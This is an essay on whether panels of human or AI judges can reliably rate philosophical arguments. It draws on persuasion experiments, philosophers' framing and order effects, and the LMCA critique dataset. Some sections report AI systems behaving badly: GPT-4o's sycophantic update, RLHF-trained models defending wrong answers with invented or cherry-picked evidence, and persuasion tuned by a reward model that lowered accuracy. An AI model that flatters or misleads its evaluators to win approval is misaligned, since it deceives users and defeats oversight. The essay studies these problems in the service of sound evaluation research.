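The professionals moved about half as far on average as the general sample, but in the same direction on every topic. This may not reflect better judgment, since they probably knew many of the arguments already and they spent 25 to 45 seconds less reading. In the general sample, Democrats, who were the less sympathetic readers, moved by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale, about two-thirds as far as Republicans, who moved by 0.88. Roughly half of the effect remained a month later.

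A developer might confuse how much evaluators disagree with how differently they respond to an argument, and these results show the difference. In the flat-tax experiment with the general public, Republicans who had read nothing favoured the tax more than Democrats did, by over a point. The op-ed raised Republicans' ratings by 1.13 points and Democrats' by 0.54. Suppose a panel consists of one typical member of each party, and the developer takes the lower of their two ratings. The panel looks diverse because its members disagree, but the op-ed still raises the lower rating, which is the Democrat's, by 0.54 points.

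### What the critics disputed

Five political scientists discussed the book in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). They largely accepted that backlash is rare but questioned how much that finding implies. John Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. The flat-tax result is close to that case, and "similar amounts" seems generous. For a panel of evaluators, the direction of the shifts matters more than their relative size, because an argument that moves everyone in its favour gets a higher score from every evaluator even if the shifts are unequal.

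Eunji Kim and Sides also doubted that the experiments resemble ordinary politics. Most political messages contain group cues, people choose what they read, and on many issues the parties have moved apart over the years. Andrew Little replied that this needn't contradict the experiments, because people who see different information can diverge even if they would all respond to it in the same way. The objection matters a great deal for predicting elections, but it matters less for a panel, whose members all have to read the same essay, as participants in a survey experiment do.

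Jamie Druckman pointed out that Coppock neither measured nor manipulated people's motives, so the book can't show that motivated reasoning never happens. In Little's view, such reasoning would often dampen the effect of information without reversing it. An evaluator can therefore move in the same direction as everyone else and still be biased. Diana Mutz recalled older studies in which longer messages persuaded people more than shorter ones that made the same points. If that holds generally, extra length exploits people as well as reward models.

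### Appeals to loyalty and appeals to everyone

A mixed panel has its best chance against group cues, such as endorsements. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) compared these cues with other messages in ten experiments on 85,191 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, they asked people how likely they would be to get one, and varied who had endorsed it. An endorsement by President Trump lowered the share who said they were likely to get vaccinated by 9 percentage points overall, lowering it among Democrats but raising it among strong Republicans. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, raised the overall share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

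In the spring of 2021, the researchers repeated the test on people who were still unvaccinated. Endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama each lowered intentions to get vaccinated by about 10 points, among Democrats as well as Republicans. Only Trump's endorsement clearly split people by party in these experiments. Earlier research on party cues had found this kind of split more widely, with a party's backing for a policy raising support among its own voters and lowering it among its opponents.

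None of the five information experiments showed a clear difference between the parties, although in two of them the data were too imprecise to rule out a gap of 10 points. Telling vaccinated adults about an expected winter surge and the value of boosters raised their intention to get one by 8 points, and the same message raised parents' intention to get boosters for their children by 16. The other three experiments had little effect on anyone.

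Baxter-King and colleagues also tested guidance from the CDC, the US public health agency. In June 2021 they asked people which mask rule they preferred, and for some of them added the words "Following CDC recommendations" to one option. Support for that option rose by 6 points, again without a clear party difference, even though the added words contained no argument. An authority that both sides trust can evidently move both sides, just as a fact can.

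This suggests that a politically mixed panel would catch appeals that work on one side and put off the other. If an essay recommends its conclusion as what decent progressives believe, it may gain with progressive readers and lose with conservative ones, and a cautious rule for combining scores will count the loss heavily. A philosophy essay might make a similar appeal by dismissing an objection because only religious people raise it. But the panel offers no special protection against appeals that work on everyone, such as a respected name or a large number of impressive facts. Training a policy against the panel would therefore favour dropping the first kind of appeal and keeping the second.

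### Does an AI need a different message for each person?

A varied panel would be harder to fool if each member needed a separate argument, because they all read the same text and an argument written for one would not persuade the rest. Experiments with AI-written messages have directly tested whether arguments need to be tailored to each person.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against people's existing opinions on immigration (1,862 participants) and on who should control what schools teach (1,819). Some people read a generic message. Others read one tailored to their personal details and beliefs, or had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or drew out their own reasons for changing their minds. Most versions moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the tailored message nor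 the conversations clearly beat the generic message. The researchers could have detected a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points, so any benefit from tailoring was probably smaller than that.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, did find a tiny benefit from personalization. The researchers had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points on average, and never more than one point under any method they tried. The two studies had different results for conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, but both found that knowing the individual adds little. Argyle and colleagues note that they tried only one kind of tailoring and that some other studies have found larger gains.

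Hackenburg and colleagues also built a procedure very close to the one that worries critics of AI philosophy. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind. Then, at every turn, they used best-of-n selection, sampling at least 12 replies and sending the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two openly available models more persuasive by 2.3 points on average, and raised the smaller one from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points, possibly because their replies varied less, leaving less to choose from.

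The models persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be persuasive. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Selection by the reward model also increased the number of claims. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

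This is the pattern we would expect from overoptimization. More evidence usually makes an argument better, so people reward it, and models optimized for their approval supply more than they can get right. A philosophical essay could win approval in the same way, by presenting more respectable-looking distinctions, citations and replies to objections than a reader has time to check. No experiment has tested this, but a panel of philosophers with opposing views would have no obvious advantage in resisting it.

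### Persuasion by true and false claims

Nearly all of these experiments measure changes in attitude, and a good argument should change attitudes too. If Democrats and Republicans both update on accurate information about a vaccine, their parallel response is a sign of shared competence. We therefore can't tell from parallel changes in attitude alone whether two groups share a competence or a weakness. The topics were also political, and most participants were members of the public with no particular reason to study the arguments. Philosophers assessing an essay in their own field may respond differently, although they are not immune to how a question is framed.

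Experiments that record whether the claims were true are more relevant here. In one test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed factual questions with a human or AI persuader. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the participants' initial answers were right, and participants were 90% confident on average on the final question. Persuaders still won agreement 60% of the time, and AI persuaders did so more often than human ones.

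Participants' accuracy on the final question rose from 50% to 61%, so on balance the conversations helped them. If each question had two possible answers and every persuader argued for the one the participant had rejected, these figures imply that people accepted about 71% of the true claims and 49% of the false ones. The advantage of true claims over false ones was statistically significant for human persuaders and narrowly missed significance for AI persuaders, but the two estimates are close enough that there may be no real difference between humans and AI.

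Warnings may help protect people from AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short notices explaining that language models can sound confident while being wrong, and that someone may have instructed them to persuade. One version also told people which side the AI would argue for. Evaluators of philosophy could receive the same kind of notice with almost no effort. It would help only if it made them better at telling good arguments from bad ones, because a reader who trusts every AI argument less will also reject more good ones.

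### When developers optimized for approval

The persuaders in those experiments were trying to persuade, whereas the developers in the cases that follow wanted helpful or correct answers and trained models on approval to get them.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more likely to flatter users, endorse their doubts, and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

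OpenAI combined several reward signals in training. Before the release, it also ran automated tests, had experts try the model, and let a small group of users compare it with the old one. The model did well on the automated tests and the users liked it, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

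A rule that gave heavy weight to the lowest score would have stopped the release. This supports conservative aggregation only weakly, because OpenAI does not report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. The episode is better evidence about what adding more raters can achieve. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the service's users at 500 million a week, across every culture. Ratings from a population that large and varied should average out nearly all of individual raters' errors, but not a shared liking for agreement.

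A mixed panel protects against one form of sycophancy. ChatGPT could agree with a socialist in one conversation and a libertarian in another, and win approval from both. It can't do this with a single essay that both of them read, because endorsing one reader's view means rejecting the other's. Evaluators with opposing views who read the same text therefore block flattery of their opinions, but not flattery that suits any reader, such as a tone that treats the reader as unusually perceptive.

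OpenAI had no answer key for its users' conversations. Wen, Zhong and colleagues chose two tasks that have one for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), so that they could compare approval with correctness. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning on ordinary reward signals, without any instruction to deceive. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after the training.

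For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots' replies to their own prompts. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
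|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. When the answer was wrong, the share of evaluators who accepted it rose from 41% to 65% with the first reward model and from 47% to 70% with the second. After training, the models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue or contained subtle causal errors. Their faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

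The Chatbot Arena result is the most worrying for panels, because having varied voters did not prevent the problem. The reward model was trained on many strangers' votes on unrelated prompts, yet the arguments it favoured misled a different group of people.

The evaluators had three minutes per question, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Many of their mistakes may have come from lack of time to check the evidence. A reader of a philosophical essay usually has the whole argument on the page, but finding a hidden flaw in it can take far longer than three minutes. The models were also small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters.

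Wen and colleagues report two further figures that say something about shared error. For the programs, one student's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with another's, but only 0.49 with the correct answers. The students agreed with each other more than they agreed with the truth. If their errors had been independent, two students' verdicts would have been related only through the truth, with a correlation of 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The excess implies a correlation between their errors of roughly

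(0.63 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) = 0.51.

By Kish's formula, a panel of such students would have at most about two effective votes, however large it was. This estimate is rough and comes from ten people who had similar training and mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests.

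## Do philosophers make independent mistakes?

A developer who wants better judges of philosophical arguments than students or the public would naturally turn to professional philosophers. They have years of practice at finding faults in arguments, and they disagree about so many conclusions that a panel of them looks varied. Researchers have tested whether their training protects them from irrelevant influences, such as the order in which they read two examples. These tests also help show whether philosophers make independent mistakes, because an influence that moves most of them in the same direction produces a shared error.

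### The order of the cases and the wording of the options

The best-known tests use the trolley problem. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, Push, someone can save the five only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. Many people find Push worse. The doctrine of double effect supports this judgment, since it holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect.

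In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics, and varied which case came first. The table shows how many people gave Push and Switch the same moral rating.

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |
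| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |

The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. People who had just judged Push tended to judge Switch more harshly, but the order had less effect on judgments of Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found shifts of similar size for cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a girl, and for cases that compare doing harm with allowing it.

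At the end, they asked the philosophers about the doctrine of double effect itself. Of those who had read Switch first, 62% supported it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. Some philosophers had apparently chosen a principle to fit judgments that the order of the cases had already influenced.

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would make the effect smaller. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialized in ethics. Some participants read a third trolley case, Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path.

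Order again affected people's judgments. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did so when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, Switch averaged 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, a shift of 0.62 standard deviations. Philosophers' shifts were not reliably smaller than other people's. But the earlier effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not recur, as 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other.

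The 2015 study also used the "Asian disease" problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. A disease threatens to kill 800 people, and the reader chooses between two programmes. One saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Half the participants read this description, and the other half read the same options described by how many people would die. A similar problem about a nuclear accident gave similar results, so the researchers combined the two sets of results.

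Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described deaths, compared with 32% when they described lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. The wording shifted philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points, slightly more than the 40 points for other academics, although that difference could be chance.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate these effects by telling half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and making them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others, and were less likely overall to rate the two trolley cases the same. But order and wording influenced them as much as they influenced the other participants.

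Expertise didn't help either. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them, and 20% claimed expertise on them, but none of these groups showed smaller order effects. The share of ethics specialists who rated the two trolley cases the same was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% among the other philosophers. With only 99 specialists, the larger shift may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that specializing in ethics reduces order effects.

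The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the disease choices could be reasonable, because a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem each person read, but choices there were closer to an even split. Their main result surprised them, and they still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote classic papers on the trolley problem, would have answered differently if the order had changed. However, they have found no level of expertise at which the effect shrinks.

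### What a shared influence does to a larger panel

If every member of a panel reads the same wording, voting makes the panel more sensitive to that wording than a single philosopher is. The table uses the 79% and 32% from the 2015 study and assumes that the members choose independently once the wording is fixed.

| Philosophers on the panel | Majority picks the gamble, options describe deaths | Majority picks the gamble, options describe lives saved |
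|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 32% |
| 3 | 89% | 24% |
| 9 | 98% | 13% |
| 101 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |

A panel of 101 would reach a clear verdict every time, but the person who wrote the question would have determined that verdict. Averaging ratings doesn't help either, because reading Push first makes panelists rate Switch about a point worse on average, however large the panel is.

The figures also give an effective number of votes. Suppose a coin toss decides which wording the whole panel reads, and one of the two programmes really is better. The wording pushes any two philosophers the same way, so their errors have a correlation of

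[(0.79 − 0.32)²/4] / (0.555 × 0.445) = 0.055/0.247 = 0.22,

where 0.555 is the average share who choose the gamble. By Kish's formula, a panel of any size would then have at most about 4.5 effective votes, even if its members had nothing else in common. The same calculation for the order effect on philosophers in 2012 gives a correlation of only 0.04 and a limit of about 26 effective votes. Order alone is therefore a minor weakness in a panel, while wording is a serious one.

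But a policy trained for approval will tend towards whichever wording and order its evaluators reward, rather than choosing at random, so even a small effect will usually work in its favour. The developer could make the evaluators' errors more independent by showing them different wordings. That is easy with a two-sentence dilemma but much harder with an essay, whose readers all see the same examples in the same order.

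Researchers can use wording effects to detect mistakes without knowing the right answer. Both descriptions offer the same choice, so if one programme is better, many philosophers must have picked the worse one under at least one description. But the programmes may be equally good. Each saves 200 people on average, so a philosopher who cares only about that average makes no mistake by choosing either. Even so, a panel whose verdict depends on the wording gives a developer no reason to prefer one programme to the other.

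The results also give only a minimum for the number of philosophers affected. The wording decided the answer for at least 47% of them (79% minus 32%). The order of the trolley cases in 2012 may have affected only a fifth, leaving the rest with steady opinions. A developer could try to recruit the steady ones, but couldn't identify them by asking, because philosophers who reported stable opinions shifted as much as the others.

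### Where philosophers do better

Many philosophers have answered such findings with the expertise defence. They argue that early experiments tested members of the public, and that a trained philosopher's intuitions (immediate judgments about cases) should be more reliable, as a chess master's are about chess positions. *Moral Intuitions: Are Philosophers Experts?* (Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 2013) explains that this defence must show both that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that they are less likely to depend on factors irrelevant to the truth.

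In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Horvath and Wiegmann tested the defence more broadly, using five effects from research on decision-making. They wrote a moral scenario for each effect and gave all five to moral philosophers and laypeople. In the Focus scenario, a man can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, "which will result in" the five being saved in one version and the fisherman being killed in the other.

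| Effect | What changes | Laypeople | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect | Outcomes described as lives saved or as deaths | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Focus | The claim mentions those saved or the one killed | Clear effect | No effect found |
| Accounting | How the reader mentally groups costs | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Decoy | An irrelevant extra option | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
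| Perspective | Whether the reader or someone else acts | No effect found | No effect found |

"Weak evidence" here means that the result passed only a more lenient statistical test. With all five scenarios combined, the manipulation influenced both groups. It influenced laypeople somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The shark case is the best evidence of a real advantage for philosophers. But Horvath and Wiegmann did not correct for testing several effects, and they acknowledge that the Prospect result would survive such a correction but the Focus result would not. They still think the Focus result would probably hold up, but say it does little to help the expertise defence, because nobody could have predicted without experiments which effects philosophers would resist. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's prospect effect, which did the most damage to the imaginary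 panel, is also the effect that philosophers most clearly share with everyone else.

The finding on Perspective removes one of the better reasons for mixing philosophers with laypeople. Tobia and colleagues had reported that both groups judged an act differently when they imagined doing it themselves, and that the two shifts were similar in size but opposite in direction. Opposite errors would be ideal for a panel because they cancel in the average. Horvath and Wiegmann's larger test suggests that neither group has this bias.

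Order effects are also less widespread than their reputation suggests. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) reviews attempts to repeat the early findings, mostly with members of the public. In one well-known case, a device in a man's head gives him true beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know why he has them. Participants must say whether he knows the temperature. In an early experiment, their answers depended on which case they had read before. When the experiment was repeated with 1,626 participants, the answers were almost identical in every condition.

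Knobe reports that even among trolley problems, order mostly affects judgments of Switch when it follows Push. Researchers found no order effect when people read Push and then a case in which someone shoves three people out of the boxcar's path, causing another person's death. Push probably affects judgments of Switch because it draws attention to the person who dies, so readers then think more about the corresponding person in Switch. If so, a writer could still exploit the effect by choosing which case to present first, but would have to find the few pairs of cases where the order matters.

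Judging a case is also a different task from judging an argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an older study in which graduate students in philosophy were much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. Philosophers also do better on short mathematical puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They may therefore still be better than other people at finding a gap in an essay, despite their results on the disease problem. But many essays in ethics rest on a reader's reaction to a case, and a philosopher who checks every inference can still accept the case because of how the author described it.

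Greater skill doesn't guarantee greater independence, as the panels of leading AI judges showed. Even if the expertise defence fully establishes that philosophers are reliable, they could still share so many of their mistakes that a hundred of them would be little better than five.

### Choosing a panel by culture, age or gender

If philosophers share errors because they come from similar backgrounds, a developer could look for evaluators from different countries, generations and genders. Whether that would help depends on how much philosophical intuitions vary between groups, which is disputed. Experimental philosophy studies these intuitions with surveys and experiments. Joshua Knobe, one of the field's founders, argued in 2019 that they vary surprisingly little, citing 30 studies with 12,696 participants.

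The longer 2021 review adds cases where people disagree. In a large international study, 47% of participants said that someone could have free will if earlier events determined everything that happens, and 53% said that no one could. The split was about the same in every region of the world. Knobe also describes a study of 14 philosophical cases where earlier work had suggested that men and women differ. The researchers found a difference in one.

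The remaining cultural differences can be small, as in a debate about names. Suppose everyone knows Gödel only as the man who proved a certain theorem, but a man called Schmidt proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. When people say "Gödel", do they mean the thief or Schmidt? Early results suggested that Western and East Asian participants had very different intuitions about this. In later data that Knobe pooled from this story and similar ones, 56% of Western answers and 45% of Asian answers favoured the thief or his equivalent. In a population split equally between the two groups, culture would account for about 1% of the variance in answers. Mixing the two cultures on a panel could therefore do very little to reduce any correlation between its members' answers to this question.

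Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse Knobe of cherry-picking. They list 100 studies that report differences in intuitions about moral cases, knowledge, free will, personal identity and other topics, and Knobe cites only four of the papers these studies come from. Even without the three largest, the studies had more than 93,000 participants. Stich and Machery also point out that nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies Knobe relied on, and that the failed replications he cited all concerned results from just two provocative papers.

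The longer list doesn't settle the matter. Stich and Machery included only studies that found a difference, so the list can't show how often researchers look for one and find nothing. It also gives no effect sizes, and with thousands of participants even a tiny difference is statistically significant. They also count personality and thinking style as demographic factors. Knobe had not, though he accepts that they matter. In the free-will data, for example, 42% of people with the lowest score on a test of reflective thinking said that determinism rules out free will, compared with 63% of those with the highest. A developer might therefore get more variety by selecting for thinking style than for nationality, though still not much.

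Knobe replies in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that the core patterns persist even in studies Stich and Machery cite. In one such study, researchers asked more than 2,000 people in 19 countries what it means when two people disagree about whether something is beautiful. The proportions varied, but the least popular answer in every region was that one person is right and the other wrong.

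Another case concerned Knobe's best-known discovery. Americans tend to say that a company boss who knowingly harms people as a side effect did so intentionally, but that a boss who knowingly helps them as a side effect did not. Participants in Samoa and Vanuatu did not show this pattern, and some groups showed the reverse. But their version of the story was about a high chief. When the researchers changed the chief to a commoner, participants became much less likely to call the help intentional. Knobe agrees with the researchers that these cultures differ in how much they defer to chiefs, not in what they count as intentional.

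That result suggests a culturally mixed panel could help when an essay's central example works only because its readers share a local attitude to bosses or chiefs, since someone from elsewhere may notice. That person will probably still miss the problem if the essay exploits a way of thinking that people everywhere share. Knobe notes that people in a wide range of cultures are also inconsistent on problems like the disease case, so a panel from 20 countries could be as easy to steer with "saved" and "die" as a panel from one. Knobe also suggests that culture may have more influence on topics parents discuss with their children, such as morality and religion, than on puzzles about knowledge or names. If so, demographic variety would be most useful for essays on practical ethics.

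If Stich and Machery are right, such variety helps more, but a developer would still need to know that the groups disagree about the step where an argument fails. A difference in intuitions also doesn't show which group is right. Adding people who reject a true premise makes the panel's errors less alike, but only because the new members are wrong about that premise.

The two sides agree on one large difference, between philosophers and everyone else. Stich and Machery describe two studies by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman of what people count as knowledge, which together included more than 1,700 North American academics. In both, philosophers judged differently from other academics and from laypeople. Knobe fully concedes that philosophers differ in this way. Starmans and Friedman suggest that training may create an "echo chamber of intuitions" by narrowing the theories that philosophers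 find acceptable. A panel of philosophers from every continent could therefore share a professional bias that a few chemists or historians would not. But philosophers may also differ from other people because they have thought harder about the cases and are right.

Widespread agreement is ambiguous in the same way. People in several cultures tend to deny that someone has knowledge if they have good reasons for a belief but are right only by luck, and most philosophers agree. Perhaps everyone shares this intuition because it is correct. Knobe considers an innate basis the obvious explanation for such patterns, but recognises that it could support either view. Innate intuitions might reveal a concept that all people share, or they might be by-products of mental mechanisms that evolved for another purpose. A developer can't tell from stability alone which intuitions to trust. In the disease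 problem, however, people's answers conflict with each other, so at least some of what they share is a weakness.

### Opposed conclusions, common mistakes

A developer might skip demographics and select philosophers for their views, which differ widely. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third of respondents supported each of the three main families of moral theory: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which emphasizes duties and rights; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Knobe cites a separate survey by David Yaden and Derek Anderson in which personality and demographics predicted almost none of philosophers' views. A panel that is mixed in other ways therefore won't reliably contain opposed conclusions, so a developer who wants them has to select for them directly.

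But people who disagree can still move in the same direction, as Democrats and Republicans did after reading the flat-tax op-ed. The philosophers in the 2015 study disagreed about principles. About 60% endorsed the doctrine of double effect. Roughly a quarter thought harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them at a distance, a tenth thought it was worse, and the others saw no difference. Yet the group's answers shifted by 47 points when "saved" became "die". Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not report whether supporters and opponents of the doctrine moved equally, but if one side had not moved at all, the other would have had to move by far more than 47 points.

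Philosophers with opposing views can even look independent while missing the same flaw. Suppose a dualist, who thinks the mind is not physical, and a physicalist, who thinks it is, review 100 essays. Half the essays argue for dualism and half for physicalism, but all of them make the mistake of inferring that something is possible because we can imagine it. Neither reviewer notices this mistake, and each accepts the 50 essays whose conclusion they like and rejects the others.

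All 100 essays deserve rejection, so each reviewer is wrong about 50, and they are never wrong about the same essay. Their errors have a correlation of −1, for which Kish's formula would give 2/(1 − 1), an unlimited number of effective votes. Taking the lower of their two scores would reject every essay, and the developer might conclude that the pair is very good at catching bad arguments. But if the next essay uses the same slide to defend a claim about personal identity on which neither reviewer has a view, both will accept it.

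The two philosophers' opposing views protected the developer only from bad arguments for conclusions they disagreed about. To learn whether two philosophers make independent mistakes about arguments, a developer would have to record which step each one objects to, and include essays whose conclusions neither opposes.

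## Can AI judges tell a good philosophical argument from a fluent one?

One way to find out which step of an argument an evaluator accepts is to ask them how well an objection to that step works. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), around this task. They use it to test whether AI judges rate objections the way experts do.

### Rating objections instead of conclusions

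Each item in LMCA pairs a position (a text arguing for a claim) with a critique of it. The paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Most of the positions came from books, blogs, magazines and students' coursework. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions.

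Cooper and colleagues ask raters to judge arguments rather than conclusions because they expect less disagreement about arguments. Philosophers have settled few of their major debates, but opposing sides often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments. The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater has to decide |
|---|---|
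| Centrality | How much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what it argues |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

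Centrality times strength measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and that Z follows from either one. Z is then 75% likely. Refuting X would lower that to 50%, a fall of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5, and it refutes a sixth of the position.

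Several rules in the rubric guard against persuasion exploits. Raters give a critique no credit for strength for appealing to authority, such as by remarking that most philosophers reject dualism, or for stating its conclusion confidently. If a position is ambiguous, they mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. This resembles taking the lowest of several reward models' scores, except that the raters compare readings of the text instead of models.

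However, a policy trained on the product of centrality and strength would do best to list every objection it could think of. A critique with one good objection and nine bad ones generally refutes the position as much as the good objection would alone, so the bad ones don't lower the product. The correctness and overall ratings are meant to penalise the bad objections, but this works only if the rater checks all ten.

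### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can establish a moral conclusion, or, as they often put it, that one can't derive "ought" from "is". One position in LMCA claims to do so:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. On this position, both premises are factual, since one is a report of what someone believes and the other is the claim that her beliefs are true.

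The first critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The word appears only as part of a report about Aunt Dahlia, so someone who accepts premise 1 has made no moral claim, just as a historian makes none by writing that many Romans believed slavery was permissible.

Another critique objects to premise 2 instead. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument needs a moral premise after all. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

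Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9. Its scores matched the experts' on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue, the four dimensions that don't depend on whether the objection works. Its scores were too high on strength (0.9, against the experts' 0, 0 and 0.1) and correctness (1, against 0.2, 0 and 0). Its reasoning included the point that premise 1 describes a belief, which defeats the critique, but then treated the premise as containing hidden moral content and labelled this a well-known fallacy.

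Both critiques are clear and open with almost the same sentence, so style can't explain the difference in their quality. The bad one resembles an objection that is often right, because many failed attempts to get from "is" to "ought" hide an "ought" in a premise. A judge that recognises the pattern without checking whether it applies will accept the critique. This was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues describe it as fairly typical of cases where a model reaches a wrong verdict without much reasoning. Showing models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

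### How closely the experts agree

To find out how much the ratings depend on the rater, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques, and two others rate 43 and 23 of them. The raters first worked without seeing each other's scores, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings about their differences. They agreed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not merely because others disagreed.

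The researchers measured the distance between two sets of ratings on a scale where 0 means identical. Half of the weight usually goes to the overall rating and half to the other dimensions.

| Ratings | Average distance from the experts' final average |
|---|---|
| Individual experts, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual experts, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

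Much of the initial disagreement seems to have come from individual raters' mistakes. Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, and this alone reduced her distance from the experts' final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best AI judges' ratings while rechecking, but felt that they helped little compared with looking again. The agreement after discussion is weaker evidence, because each expert's own ratings are part of the average and people who have talked for hours may come to share mistakes as well as insights.

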